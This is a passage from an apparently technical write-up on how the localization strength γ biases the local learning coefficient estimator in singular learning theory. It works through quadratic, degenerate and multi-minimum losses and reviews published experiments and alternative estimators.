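The preconditioner does not explain the invariance. If the noise is scaled to match, a preconditioner changes how fast the sampler moves in each direction, but it leaves the sampled distribution the same. In the coordinates of the original network, the preconditioned run has the original loss gradient and the original noise, but the pull towards w* is α² times stronger in one layer and α² times weaker in the other. (This assumes that the first layer is the one multiplied by α and that the code also scaled the noise. The printed formulas divide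 the first layer by α and leave the noise unscaled, and a sampler that followed them literally would not be invariant.)

A range of eight orders of magnitude must include an α of at least 10⁴ or at most 10⁻⁴. At that value the preconditioner multiplies the pull on one layer by at least 10⁸, and the steps diverge unless the product of step size and γ is below 4·10⁻⁸. Lau and colleagues do not give γ for this test, but either it or the step size must have been very small. The formula for λ̂ predicts constant estimates when localization is weak, so the results are good evidence for invariance in that regime, but not when γ is large enough to make the localization term comparable to the loss.

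Ji and colleagues measure each weight's displacement in units of the root-mean-square size of the weights in its tensor, and apply the Gaussian to these relative displacements. Multiplying a whole tensor by α also multiplies its root-mean-square size by α, so the exact estimate at a given γ stays the same. The estimate can still change under a ReLU rescaling that gives each hidden unit its own factor, because weights in the same tensor are then multiplied by different factors, while their root-mean-square size changes by a single factor.

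## Quadratic directions and the curvature threshold

When the loss is quadratic around w*, the estimate has an exact formula. Let H be the Hessian of L_n at w*, and let x_i be the displacement from w* along its i-th eigenvector. The eigenvalue h_i is the curvature in that direction, which is positive or zero at a minimum. The excess loss is

K_n = ½·Σ h_i·x_i².

The Gaussian term pulls equally in all directions, so it is still (γ/2)·Σ x_i² in these coordinates, and the localized posterior is proportional to

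exp(−½·Σ (t·h_i + γ)·x_i²).

The x_i are therefore independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance 1/(t·h_i + γ). The mean of K_n is ½·Σ h_i/(t·h_i + γ), and multiplying by t gives

λ̂ = ½·Σ t·h_i/(t·h_i + γ).

### Which directions count

A direction contributes almost ½ if its curvature is far above γ/t, exactly ¼ if its curvature equals γ/t, and almost nothing if its curvature is far below γ/t. The samples would typically spread to a distance of 1/√(t·h_i) under the loss alone and 1/√γ under the Gaussian alone. If the loss sets the tighter limit, the mean excess loss in that direction is about 1/(2t) whatever the curvature, because the samples spread less in steeper directions. Physicists call this equipartition, and *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) extends it to Bayesian statistics. If the Gaussian sets the tighter limit,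 it keeps the samples closer to the center, so the mean excess loss is smaller.

The change is gradual. A direction's contribution falls from 90% to 10% of its full value as γ rises by a factor of 81.

The example uses t = 10⁴ and four directions with curvatures 1, 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 0. The first three affect the loss, so the learning coefficient is 1.5. The middle columns give each direction's contribution.

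| γ | Threshold γ/t | h = 1 | h = 10⁻² | h = 10⁻⁴ | h = 0 | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0 | 1.495 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.250 | 0 | 1.245 |
| 100 | 10⁻² | 0.495 | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.750 |

A small γ brings the estimate close to 1.5 but lets the samples spread further. In the direction with zero curvature, their standard deviation is 0.1 at γ = 100 and 10 at γ = 0.01, and a real network's loss is unlikely to stay quadratic over a distance of 10. The formula depends only on t/γ, so raising t to 10⁶ at γ = 1 also gives 1.495, with a standard deviation of only 1. The sampler then needs smaller steps, because the loss gradient in its update is 100 times larger.

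For the same reason, a given γ sets different curvature thresholds for datasets of different sizes. Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 throughout their tests on deep linear networks, with 100,000 examples for the smaller networks and a million for the larger ones. At β = 1/log n, the thresholds are about 1.2·10⁻⁴ and 1.4·10⁻⁵. This difference probably had little effect, because the inputs ranged from −10 to 10 and the random weights had variance 1, so most of the nonzero curvatures should be far above both thresholds. But that also makes the close match with theory weak evidence about networks with many curvatures near the threshold.

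Directions below the threshold can add a lot to the estimate if there are enough of them. A million directions, each with curvature 1% of the threshold, add about 4,950, as much as 9,900 steep directions would.

The formula assumes exact sampling. With a finite step size ε, a Langevin chain's variance in direction i is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ε·(t·h_i + γ)/4), so a steep direction can contribute more than ½. Cai simulated the one-parameter loss w² with t = 10⁴ and γ = ¼, where exact sampling would give 0.500. At the step size used, the corrected value was 0.526, and the chains gave 0.528 on average. With steps twice as large, the corrected value was 0.556, and the chains gave 0.555.

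### The number of well-determined parameters

The sum in the formula is older than the estimator. MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), studied how strongly to regularize a model that fits a curve through noisy data. The regularizer is a Gaussian prior of strength α, and the number of parameters that the data determine well is

Σ λ_a/(λ_a + α),

where the λ_a are the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the data term, here t·h_i. (MacKay writes γ for this number, which is unrelated to the localization strength.) With α = γ the sum is 2λ̂, and Ji and colleagues accordingly describe the quadratic estimate as half of MacKay's number.

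MacKay also shows how to choose α from the data. At the most probable α, α times the sum of squared fitted parameters, measured from the centre of the prior, equals the number of well-determined parameters. This rule does not work for γ, because the estimator's Gaussian is centred on the fitted parameters. The sum of squares is therefore zero, and the two sides of the equation agree only as γ goes to infinity.

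If we ignore the difference between L_n and the population loss, the quadratic formula never gives more than the true coefficient. Each term in the sum is less than 1, so λ̂ is at most half the rank of the Hessian. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that the rank is at most 2λ(w*) at any local minimum of an analytic loss. Their proof uses a smooth change of coordinates to split the excess loss into a quadratic part and a remainder in the other coordinates. The quadratic part contributes half the rank to the coefficient, and the remainder can only add to it, which happens when some directions are flatter than quadratic but not completely flat. The bound applies to the formula but not to every run of the estimator, because samples can leave the region where the quadratic approximation holds.

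### A spectrum without a gap

If a network's curvatures were all either far above the threshold or far below it, with some in each group, the estimate would be nearly the same over a wide range of γ. Ji and colleagues found no such gap in Pythia-1B. They estimated the spectrum of curvatures for each of the model's 144 attention heads and MLP blocks at 154 training checkpoints. Their loss was the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions on a bracket-matching task, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum.

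At the final checkpoint, the quadratic estimate kept growing with t/γ, roughly as (t/γ)^0.6 for t/γ between 10⁴ and 10⁶. Within that range, dividing γ by 100 would multiply the estimate by about 16. The estimate there is a count of the curvatures above a cutoff that the user sets. The quadratic formula was accurate as long as the samples stayed where the model's predictions were preserved. At t/γ = 10⁴, the fourth-order terms changed the estimate by only about 0.03%.

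How the estimate varies with γ depends on the spectrum of curvatures. If every tenfold range contained equally many curvatures, the estimate would fall linearly with log γ. This might explain the log-linear dependence on γ that *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* reports, although the length of the sampling run could also contribute.

A single run can show whether many curvatures are near the threshold. Write s_i for t·h_i/(t·h_i + γ), the share of its full contribution that direction i makes. Cai shows that for a quadratic loss the variance-based estimator, t² times the variance of the loss, equals ½·Σ s_i². A direction at the threshold adds ⅛ to it, compared with ¼ for λ̂. The two estimates differ by

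½·Σ s_i·(1 − s_i),

which is also the rate at which λ̂ falls as the natural logarithm of γ rises. In the example at γ = 1, λ̂ is 1.245 and the variance-based estimate is 1.115. The difference of 0.130 comes almost entirely from the direction with curvature 10⁻⁴.

The comparison works only after subtracting minibatch noise from the variance. In Cai's MNIST networks, this noise made up 55% to 78% of the raw variance at the three checkpoints examined.

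LaMont and Wiggins found the same squared shares in a quantity they call the learning capacity, which measures how fast predictions improve as data are added. For a normal distribution with K unknown means and a Gaussian prior, it is

K/(2·(1 + N₀/N)²),

where N is the number of observations and N₀ is the number that the prior is worth. Here N₀/N corresponds to γ/(t·h). With few observations the prior determines the parameters, and they stop contributing. LaMont and Wiggins call this high-temperature freeze-out, by analogy with the positions of gas particles in a box, which add nothing to the heat capacity of the gas.

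### Strong localization

If γ is far above t·h_i in every direction, we can drop t·h_i from the denominators, and the formula becomes

λ̂ ≈ t·tr(H)/(2γ),

where tr(H) is the sum of all the curvatures. In the example, tr(H) is 1.0101. At γ = 10⁶ the approximation gives 0.00505, and the exact value is 0.00500. At γ = 100 the approximation would give 50.5 instead of 0.750, because the steepest direction is still well above the threshold.

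In this limit the estimator is a familiar measure of flatness. Flatness measures inspired by PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a randomized predictor's error on new data, add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each trained parameter and take the mean rise in loss, which is approximately ½·σ²·tr(H). Lau and colleagues point out that their estimator is such a measure, apart from the factor t, with the localized posterior in place of the Gaussian. They argue that this difference is important because the posterior of a singular model is not Gaussian. Under strong localization, however, the loss hardly affects where the samples go, so the localized posterior is practically a Gaussian with σ² = 1/γ.

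The estimate is then the average curvature multiplied by t·d/(2γ). This is not a learning coefficient, because doubling the loss doubles the estimate but doesn't change the coefficient. The directions with the highest curvature dominate the estimate. In the example, the direction with curvature 1 contributes 99% of the trace but only a third of the coefficient. Rescaling the weights also changes the estimate. For the network with one hidden unit in the previous section, the estimates at (u, v) = (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) differ by a factor of 50 in this limit. A simple test for this regime is whether doubling γ halves the estimate.

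Ji and colleagues found that the trace and the count can behave differently during training. They measured the causal effect of each component in Pythia-1B by setting its output weights to zero and recording how much the predictions changed. They then correlated changes in this effect between successive checkpoints with changes in the geometry. Among the 26 components of the bracket-matching circuit, the median correlation was 0.56 for the trace and 0.09 for the quadratic estimate at t/γ = 10⁶. Among the other 118 components, the median correlations were 0.49 and 0.47. They attribute this difference to the circuit components becoming more important by steepening the loss in directions the loss already constrained, which raises the trace but not the count. However, much of the correlation with the trace reflected a trend shared by the whole model.

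### An identity for any loss

The integration by parts that gave the samples' distance from w* in the previous section also shows how the loss and the Gaussian divide the directions between them, even if the loss is not quadratic. With U = t·L_n + (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖², the derivative of x_i·e^(−U) with respect to x_i integrates to zero, so the mean of x_i·∂U/∂x_i is 1. Summing over all d coordinates gives

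t·E[(w − w*)·∇L_n(w)] + γ·E‖w − w*‖² = d.

The identity does not require w* to be a minimum.

For a quadratic loss, direction i contributes γ/(t·h_i + γ) to the second term. This is 1 at zero curvature, ½ at the threshold, and close to 0 in steep directions. So γ·E‖w − w*‖² counts the directions constrained by the Gaussian rather than by the loss. In the example at γ = 1 it is 1.51, which leaves 2.49 of the four directions constrained by the loss. Half of 2.49 is the estimate, 1.245. MacKay writes the number of well-determined parameters in the same way, as the total number minus α times the trace of the posterior covariance.

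The argument extends to losses that are homogeneous of degree p around w*, which means that multiplying the displacement by c multiplies the excess loss by c^p. For such a loss, (w − w*)·∇L_n is p times the excess loss, by Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. The first term of the identity is then p·λ̂, and

λ̂ = (d − γ·E‖w − w*‖²)/p.

For the degree-4 loss w₁²·w₂², this gives λ̂ = ½ − γ·E‖w‖²/4. Cai derives the same relation from the sampler's update rule in the limit of small steps.

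The number of directions that the Gaussian confines, γ·E‖w‖², need not approach a whole number as t grows. The loss w₁²·w₂⁴ has degree 6 and learning coefficient 1/4, so γ·E‖w‖² tends to 2 − 6/4 = ½. At large t the samples lie close to the horizontal axis, where w₁ has a density proportional to |w₁|^(−1/2)·exp(−γ·w₁²/2). The loss contributes the first factor, which makes small values of |w₁| more likely but does not confine w₁. The Gaussian contributes the second, which does.

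In a large network, the distance of the samples from w* gives a much noisier estimate of λ̂ than their loss does. Suppose the loss is quadratic, with a million parameters and λ̂ = 100. Then γ·‖w − w*‖² averages 999,800 and varies by about 1,400 from sample to sample, so it takes about 5,000 independent samples to estimate λ̂ to within 10. A single sample of the loss is that accurate, because the standard deviation of t·K_n is at most √λ̂. The distance is more useful for checking the sampler, because if the two terms of the identity do not add up to approximately d, the samples do not follow the localized posterior.

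## Degenerate directions and slow convergence

For the loss x⁴, the quadratic formula gives zero at every γ, because the curvature at the minimum is zero. The learning coefficient is 1/4, and the estimator gives this value if the Gaussian is weak enough. How weak it must be depends on how flat the minimum is.

### Flatter minima need weaker localization

Take a single parameter x with K = x^(2k), where k is a positive integer. The learning coefficient is 1/(2k), and the localized posterior is proportional to

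exp(−t·x^(2k) − γ·x²/2).

If we measure x in units of the Gaussian's standard deviation by writing x = u/√γ, the exponent becomes

−(t/γ^k)·u^(2k) − u²/2,

and the quantity that the estimator averages, t·K, becomes (t/γ^k)·u^(2k). Both t and γ now appear only in the ratio t/γ^k, so λ̂ depends only on that ratio.

When the ratio is large, the loss keeps x within about t^(−1/(2k)) of the minimum, where the Gaussian is practically flat, and λ̂ is close to 1/(2k). The identity from integration by parts gives the first correction:

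λ̂ ≈ (1/2k)·(1 − c·γ/t^(1/k)),

where c is 0.50, 0.34 and 0.32 for k = 1, 2 and 3. When the ratio is small, the Gaussian alone determines the spread, and λ̂ falls towards zero as t/γ for k = 1, 3t/γ² for k = 2 and 15t/γ³ for k = 3. The change happens around γ = t^(1/k). At t = 10⁴ this is 10,000 for a quadratic loss, 100 for a fourth power and only 22 for a sixth power.

Under exact sampling at t = 10⁴, the estimates are:

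| γ | K = x² | K = x⁴ | K = x⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.249 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.242 | 0.144 |
| 100 | 0.498 | 0.180 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 0.476 | 0.023 | 0.0001 |
| True λ | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.167 |

At γ = 100, the estimate is half a percent too low for x², 28% too low for x⁴ and 76% too low for x⁶. Strong localization exaggerates the differences between minima because it lowers the estimate most where the coefficient is smallest. More data reduce this error most slowly in the flat directions. For the estimate to be within 10% of the true value at γ = 100, t must be about 450 for x², 100,000 for x⁴ and 28 million for x⁶.

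The same rescaling works with several parameters. If K is homogeneous of degree p around w*, λ̂ depends only on t/γ^(p/2). Lau and colleagues tested a two-parameter model with K proportional to (w₁ − 1)²·(w₁² + w₂²)⁴. Near the origin, K grows as the eighth power of the distance, so λ is 1/4 there. Around the line w₁ = 1, K grows as the square of the distance from the line, and λ is 1/2. With 1,000 data points, γ has to be well below about 4 for an accurate estimate at the origin. They used γ = 0.2, and over 500 repeats the estimates at the two minima clustered around the true values. With γ = 100, their setting for MNIST, exact sampling at the origin would have given an estimate of about 0.001.

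### Multiplicity 2: the loss u²v²

The loss K = u²v² has λ = 1/2, like a single quadratic direction, but its multiplicity is 2. Cai gives an exact formula for the estimate when the Gaussian is centred at the origin. To derive it, we integrate over v first. For a fixed u, v is Gaussian with variance 1/(γ + 2tu²), which leaves

Z(t) = √(2π) · ∫ exp(−γu²/2) / √(γ + 2tu²) du.

Substituting u = √(γ/2t)·sinh θ turns this into a standard integral:

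Z(t) = √(π/t) · e^z · K₀(z), with z = γ²/(8t).

Here K₀ is a modified Bessel function, as is K₁ below; neither has anything to do with the excess loss K. The derivative of K₀ is −K₁, so λ̂ = −t·Z′(t)/Z(t) gives

λ̂ = ½ + z·(1 − K₁(z)/K₀(z)).

For small z, z·K₁(z) is close to 1 and K₀(z) is close to log(2/z) − 0.577, where 0.577 is Euler's constant. The formula then becomes

λ̂ ≈ ½ − 1/(log(16t/γ²) − 0.577).

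At t = 10⁴ this is 0.43 for γ = 0.25 and 0.41 for γ = 1. At γ = 100, z is too large for the approximation, and the exact formula gives 0.18. The estimate depends only on t/γ², as the scaling rule requires for a loss of degree 4. The error shrinks like one over a logarithm, whereas for x⁴ it shrinks like γ/√t. At γ = 1, halving the error of 0.088 would require raising t from 10⁴ to about 9·10⁸, and reducing it to 0.01 would require a t of about 3·10⁴². Lowering γ by a factor of 300 would also halve the error, but the samples would then spread 17 times further along the axes.

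The reason is easiest to see one value of u at a time. For fixed u, the mean of t·u²v² is

½ · 2tu²/(γ + 2tu²),

which is close to ½ unless |u| is smaller than about √(γ/2t). The estimate is therefore too low by an amount proportional to the probability of such small values. Between √(γ/2t) and 1/√γ, the density of u falls like 1/|u|, so each factor of ten in |u| has the same probability. At t = 10⁴ and γ = 1 this range runs from 0.007 to 1, a little over two factors of ten. Multiplying t by 100 adds only one more, and the share of the small values shrinks accordingly.

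Replacing the Gaussian with a hard boundary would not speed up convergence. For the square |u|, |v| ≤ 1, the area where the loss is at most ε is 4·√ε·(1 + ½·log 1/ε), and integrating it against e^(−tε) gives an estimate of ½ − 1/(log t + 1.96). That is 0.41 at t = 10⁴, the same as for the Gaussian with γ = 1. In general, multiplicity m gives Z(t) a factor of (log t)^(m−1), whose logarithmic derivative contributes an error of about −(m−1)/log t. The localization sets the scale that t is compared with inside the logarithm.

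These biases matter for settings in current use. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* uses γ = 5 and β = 30/n, so t is only 30. The paper interprets its absolute values only up to a scale that depends on the estimator, and relies on comparisons made with fixed settings. But the scale factor varies between minima even when the settings are fixed. At these settings, exact sampling recovers 92% of the coefficient for x², 74% for x⁴ and 38% for u²v², so comparisons between minima of the same kind are safer than comparisons between different kinds.

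### Cai's sweep of Gaussian widths

Cai ran Langevin chains on u²v² at t = 10⁴ with ten Gaussian widths h from 0.05 to 50 (γ from 400 down to 0.0004). For each width, Cai ran five trials of 100,000 steps with exact gradients and discarded the first 30% of each. The Gaussian was centred at (0.2, 0.2), slightly off the minimum. The last column of the table gives t times the mean loss, measured from the true minimum of zero and averaged over the trials. The columns before it give exact values from the Bessel formula and from numerical integration.

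| Width h | γ | Exact, centre (0, 0) | Exact, centre (0.2, 0.2) | Cai's chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 0.04 | 1.80 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.0004 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The value is high at the smallest width because the Gaussian's centre is displaced. The excess loss at the centre, (0.2, 0.2), is 0.0016, or 16 after multiplying by t, and a narrow Gaussian keeps the samples where the loss is lower than this but still elevated. The estimator λ̂ would subtract the 16 and come out strongly negative. As the Gaussian widens, the samples reach the axes, and from a width of 0.5 the centre's position hardly affects the value.

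From a width of 1 upwards, the chains' estimates stay at about 0.39, and those at 10, 20 and 50 agree to four decimals. The exact value keeps rising with the logarithm of the width, so Cai warns against treating this as the plateau where the estimate no longer depends on γ. The estimates probably level off because the runs are too short, since 100,000 steps of this size let a chain move only about one unit along an axis. The trials also varied by 0.06 to 0.07 at these widths, as much as the rise that the chains missed.

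Cai concludes that the width is part of what the method measures, "not merely a numerical stabilizer". On this view, t and h determine the finite-scale value, while step size, run length and minibatch noise cause errors in estimating it. Cai recommends stating the width and checking which features of a result persist across several widths. The exact formula supports this position, since at t = 10⁴ no width in the sweep gives 0.50 and there is no natural point to stop widening.

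### Estimates for monomials

Lau and colleagues ran a test on losses of this kind in the first version of their paper. The model is y = w₁^a·w₂^b·x plus noise of variance 1/4, with standard normal inputs x. The true parameter is zero, so the excess loss is 2·w₁^(2a)·w₂^(2b). They generated 1,000 data points, set β = 1/log n, and repeated each experiment ten times with new data. They compared Langevin sampling at γ = 1, in chains of 10,000 steps, with the No-U-Turn Sampler, which explores such distributions more thoroughly. The table shows mean estimates, with standard deviations in brackets.

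| Monomial | True λ | No-U-Turn | Langevin |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁·w₂³ | 0.17 | 0.12 (0.04) | 0.11 (0.07) |
| w₁·w₂² | 0.25 | 0.19 (0.11) | 0.14 (0.12) |
| w₁·w₂ | 0.50 | 0.33 (0.15) | 0.32 (0.14) |
| w₁ | 0.50 | 0.43 (0.12) | 0.47 (0.13) |
| w₂ | 0.50 | 0.41 (0.12) | 0.45 (0.11) |

Lau and colleagues conclude that the estimates correlate well with the true values, and say they aim to rank the coefficients correctly. But all the mean estimates are too low, and better sampling does not fix this.

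Even for the single parameters w₁ and w₂, the estimates are too low, although the loss is quadratic and γ = 1 is negligible. Lau and colleagues use the training loss at the true parameter as the baseline, but with finite data the minimum of the training loss is slightly away from that point. This makes the baseline too high and lowers λ̂ by β/2 on average, or 0.07. The expected estimate is then 0.43 with a standard deviation of 0.10, close to what they found.

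The multiplicity adds a larger error for w₁·w₂. The factor of 2 in the loss doubles the scale t from 145 to 290, and the formula for u²v² then gives 0.37 at γ = 1. The No-U-Turn runs apparently had no Gaussian, only a flat prior on the square from −5 to 5, for which the hard-boundary formula gives 0.43. The baseline error lowers these values by about another 0.06, to 0.32 and 0.37. The measured values, 0.32 and 0.33, agree with them within the uncertainty of ten repeats. w₁·w₂ and w₁ have the same learning coefficient and differ only in multiplicity, but a user who knew only the estimates would conclude that w₁·w₂ is more degenerate.

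Lau and colleagues also plot sample paths at γ = 0.0001, 1 and 10,000 to show the effect of localization. At γ = 10,000, exact sampling with the same data size would give learning coefficient estimates of about 0.03 for w₁ and 0.000003 for w₁·w₂.

### Variance and multi-temperature estimators

Several other estimators avoid the baseline. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) review them in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* and show how they are related. These estimators use the fact that the mean of n·L_n rises by about λ for each unit of temperature 1/β, a slope that does not depend on the loss at w*. Watanabe proposed measuring the mean at two temperatures and dividing the change in the mean by the change in temperature. Susan Wei and colleagues, in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, fitted a straight line to the means at several temperatures. Toru Imai's variance-based estimator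 uses the exact slope at one temperature, which is β² times the variance of n·L_n, so it needs samples at only that temperature.

For the single parameters in the monomial test, using the slope of the mean loss against temperature would remove the whole error of 0.07, because noise in the data moves the minimum without changing how the mean loss rises with temperature. Singular models do not generally benefit this much. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku, 2025) gives the variance-based estimator's error as order 1/√(log n), the same order as the mean-based estimator's.

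Noise in the loss evaluations inflates the variance, and its contribution can be much larger than the estimate itself. In Cai's main experiment on u²v², with h = 2, each evaluation had a noise of only 0.002, and Cai averaged 64 of them at each sampled state. The variance of the remaining noise, multiplied by t² = 10⁸, adds 6.25 to an estimate that should be 0.42, and the raw result was 6.68. Cai measured the noise from the spread among the 64 evaluations and subtracted its contribution, which gave 0.43 ± 0.10. A mean-based estimate that used the lowest noisy loss along the run as its baseline gave 11.0. Cai's correction does not remove the errors from finite steps, short runs or noisy gradients.

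An estimate from several temperatures depends on which ones the user picks, because at finite n the mean loss is not exactly linear in 1/β. Ferry and colleagues therefore fit a parabola instead of a line and take its slope at β = 1/log n. They sample at twelve temperatures with a Langevin method that accepts or rejects each step, which removes the finite-step error. This procedure makes the estimate less sensitive to the choice of temperatures. But the variance-based estimator measures the same slope, so the parabola does not extrapolate to infinite t.

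They applied these estimators to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a network by adding a product B·A of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. When B·A allows a higher rank than the task needs, the spare columns of B multiply the spare rows of A, and the loss depends on them roughly as u²v² depends on u and v. In a synthetic regression with 2,000 data points, a true update of rank 1 and an allowed rank of 8, all the estimates were far above the quadratic prediction, which omits these products, but below the theoretical value for a model in which the data can distinguish every change to the weight matrix. Ferry and colleagues show that a real network can violate that assumption, which lowers the coefficient. Slow convergence may also explain some of the gap.

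All these estimators can use the same Gaussian, and Ferry and colleagues use γ = 1 in a task with handwritten digits. For K = x^(2k) at a single temperature, the variance-based estimate again depends only on t/γ^k. It equals λ̂ minus the rate at which λ̂ rises with log t, so it is lower than λ̂ wherever λ̂ is still rising. For x⁴ at t = 10⁴ and γ = 100, it is 0.15, compared with 0.18 for λ̂ and a true value of 0.25. For u²v² at the same settings, it is 0.13, compared with 0.18 for λ̂ and a true value of 0.50.

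Agreement between the estimators is weak evidence that they have converged. For u²v² at t = 10⁴ and γ = 1, λ̂ is 0.412, the variance-based estimate is 0.405, and the two-temperature estimate with a second t of 40,000 is 0.409. These differ by less than 0.01, but all are about 0.09 below the true value of 0.50. With multiplicity 2, the difference between λ̂ and the variance-based estimate is approximately the square of the error in λ̂, so adding the square root of that difference, 0.088, to λ̂ would recover 0.50. This correction requires knowing the multiplicity and measuring a difference of 0.008. In Cai's experiments, the estimates varied by more than five times that much from trial to trial.

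## What a fixed localization strength converges to as data grow

The estimates for u²v² converge slowly. Their limit is the local learning coefficient because the Gaussian is centred on the most degenerate minimizer and no parameter has lower loss. At a general local minimum, either or both of these conditions can fail. If sampling is exact, γ is fixed and β = 1/log n, then t = n/log n grows with the data, and λ̂ can tend to λ(w*), to a smaller coefficient belonging to another minimum, or to minus infinity.

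### The Gaussian as an ordinary prior

Watanabe's theorems allow any prior density that is positive at the best parameters, and a Gaussian is positive everywhere. The theorems also require a compact parameter set, on which the Gaussian factor lies between exp(−γD²/2) and 1, where D is the largest distance from w* to any parameter. The factor therefore raises the free energy by at most γD²/2 for every n. Like any prior the theorems allow, it leaves λ and m unchanged, and both describe the whole parameter space.

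Let w₀ be a global minimizer of L, and let λ be the global learning coefficient. Subtracting n·L_n(w*) from Watanabe's expansion of the tempered mean at β = 1/log n, and dividing by log n, gives

λ̂ = λ − (n/log n)·(L_n(w*) − L_n(w₀)) + O_p(1/√(log n)).

This formula depends on the centre of the Gaussian only through the loss there, and it does not depend on γ. Gaussians centred at two different global minimizers therefore give the same limit, even if the minimizers have different local coefficients.

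If w* is a global minimizer and no other global minimizer is more degenerate, the middle term vanishes and λ equals λ(w*), so the estimator converges to the local coefficient.

If a more degenerate global minimizer exists anywhere in the parameter space, the middle term still vanishes, but λ is the coefficient of that minimizer. Ferry and colleagues point out that if two minimizers have the same λ but different multiplicities m, the one with the larger m dominates. The samples gradually move to it, which slows the convergence but does not change the limit.

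If some parameter has lower loss than w*, let ΔL = L(w*) − L(w₀) be the difference. The middle term is then −(n/log n)·ΔL, plus noise of the smaller order √n/log n, and λ̂ goes to minus infinity. This happens even without a compact parameter set, because the mean loss under the localized posterior approaches the lowest value the loss takes anywhere. In Watanabe's proof, parameters with an excess loss above n^(−1/4) contribute negligibly. For ΔL = 0.01, w* itself is one of these parameters once n exceeds 10⁸.

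The middle term vanishes at a global minimizer only if all global minimizers make the same predictions, so that their training losses agree on every dataset. Lau and colleagues assume this as part of relatively finite variance, and it holds automatically if some parameter reproduces the data distribution exactly. Otherwise, two minimizers can have the same population loss but fit different examples well. Their training losses then differ by order 1/√n, and multiplying by n/log n gives a difference of order √n/log n. The other minimizer fits better on about half of all datasets, which makes λ̂ increasingly negative. On the rest, w* fits better and λ̂ approaches λ(w*), even if the other minimizer is more degenerate. Elliott and colleagues mention an example by Nagayasu and Watanabe in which the lack of a unique best prediction adds a larger term than usual to the free energy.

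### How fast the limits appear

The table shows λ̂ at γ = 1, ignoring noise in the training loss. The first two columns of estimates are for K = w₁²·w₂⁴ with w* at (0, 3) and at (0, 5). The local coefficient is 1/2 at both points and 1/4 at the origin. The last column is for a one-parameter loss with two valleys shaped like x², three units apart. The Gaussian is centred in one valley, and the other is 0.001 lower.

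| n | t = n/log n | Centre (0, 3) | Centre (0, 5) | Lower valley elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 145 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10⁴ | 1,086 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 10⁵ | 8,686 | 0.37 | 0.50 | −8.1 |
| 10⁶ | 72,382 | 0.34 | 0.50 | −72 |
| 10⁹ | 4.8·10⁷ | 0.27 | 0.50 | −48,000 |
| 10¹² | 3.6·10¹⁰ | 0.26 | 0.49 | −3.6·10⁷ |

Both estimates for w₁²·w₂⁴ tend to 1/4, but the one centred at (0, 5) has hardly changed after a trillion examples. The Gaussian's weight at the origin is e^(−12.5) times its weight at the centre, or about four millionths, and the odds in favour of the origin grow only like t^(1/4). A difference in loss takes effect much more abruptly, because the odds in favour of the lower valley grow exponentially with t.

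For almost any trained network, some other parameter has lower loss, so the estimate usually tends to minus infinity as data grow. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters to infer a linear rule from examples in the input, and drew the rules from a fixed set. With a set of intermediate size, the networks first approached ridge regression, which works for any rule, and later specialized in the rules of the set, which lowered the loss. The researchers attribute this sequence to a tradeoff between loss and complexity that shifts towards the more accurate solution as training proceeds. The same tradeoff affects the estimator, because a Gaussian of fixed strength centred at the ridge-like stage still gives some weight to the specialized solution,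 and with enough data the localized posterior moves there.

In practice, sampling runs seldom reach this limit, probably because they are too short, as a later section explains. Elliott and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a grid. An early policy moved up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese was. Its learning coefficient estimate averaged 28 across 25 training runs, with a standard deviation of 6. Much better policies exist, so exact sampling at fixed γ would eventually give a negative estimate as the data grow.

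### What a negative estimate means

Barajas-Solano argues that λ̂ must be positive at a local minimum of the training loss, and that a negative estimate therefore shows that w* is not a minimum. This holds for a global minimum, where no sample can have lower loss. At a local minimum, the estimate can be negative if the samples reach a lower minimum, as in the last column of the table.

Barajas-Solano often found negative estimates when the assumed standard deviation of the errors, σ, was 0.01, and chose σ = 1 for the main experiments. The loss is the mean squared error divided by 2σ², so this choice divides the effective sampling scale by 10,000. It also makes negative estimates almost impossible to see. A squared error cannot be negative, so λ̂ cannot be lower than −t times the loss at w*. One of the trained networks had a mean squared error of about 1.9·10⁻⁵. With 256 evaluation points,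 its estimate could fall to −4.3 at σ = 0.01, but only to −0.0004 at σ = 1. The absence of negative estimates at σ = 1 is therefore weak evidence that no better minima were nearby.

The two-temperature and variance-based estimators do not use the loss at w*, so they avoid the negative values. Avoiding them is a drawback here, because if the samples have moved to a better minimum, the estimators return a plausible positive number that describes a different network. At fixed γ, the two-temperature estimate converges to the global coefficient from any centre. The variance-based estimate has the same limit, since the mean and the variance are derivatives of the same free energy and, as Cai notes, share an asymptotic coefficient.

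### The conjecture of Lau and colleagues

Lau and colleagues do not claim to have proved that their estimator converges to λ(w*). In an appendix, they state that Watanabe's proofs extend directly to the free energy with the Gaussian factor,

F_n(w*, γ) = n·L_n(w*) + λ̃(w*)·log n − (m−1)·log log n + R_n,

where R_n is a remainder, and to the local WBIC, the mean of n·L_n under the localized posterior at β = 1/log n:

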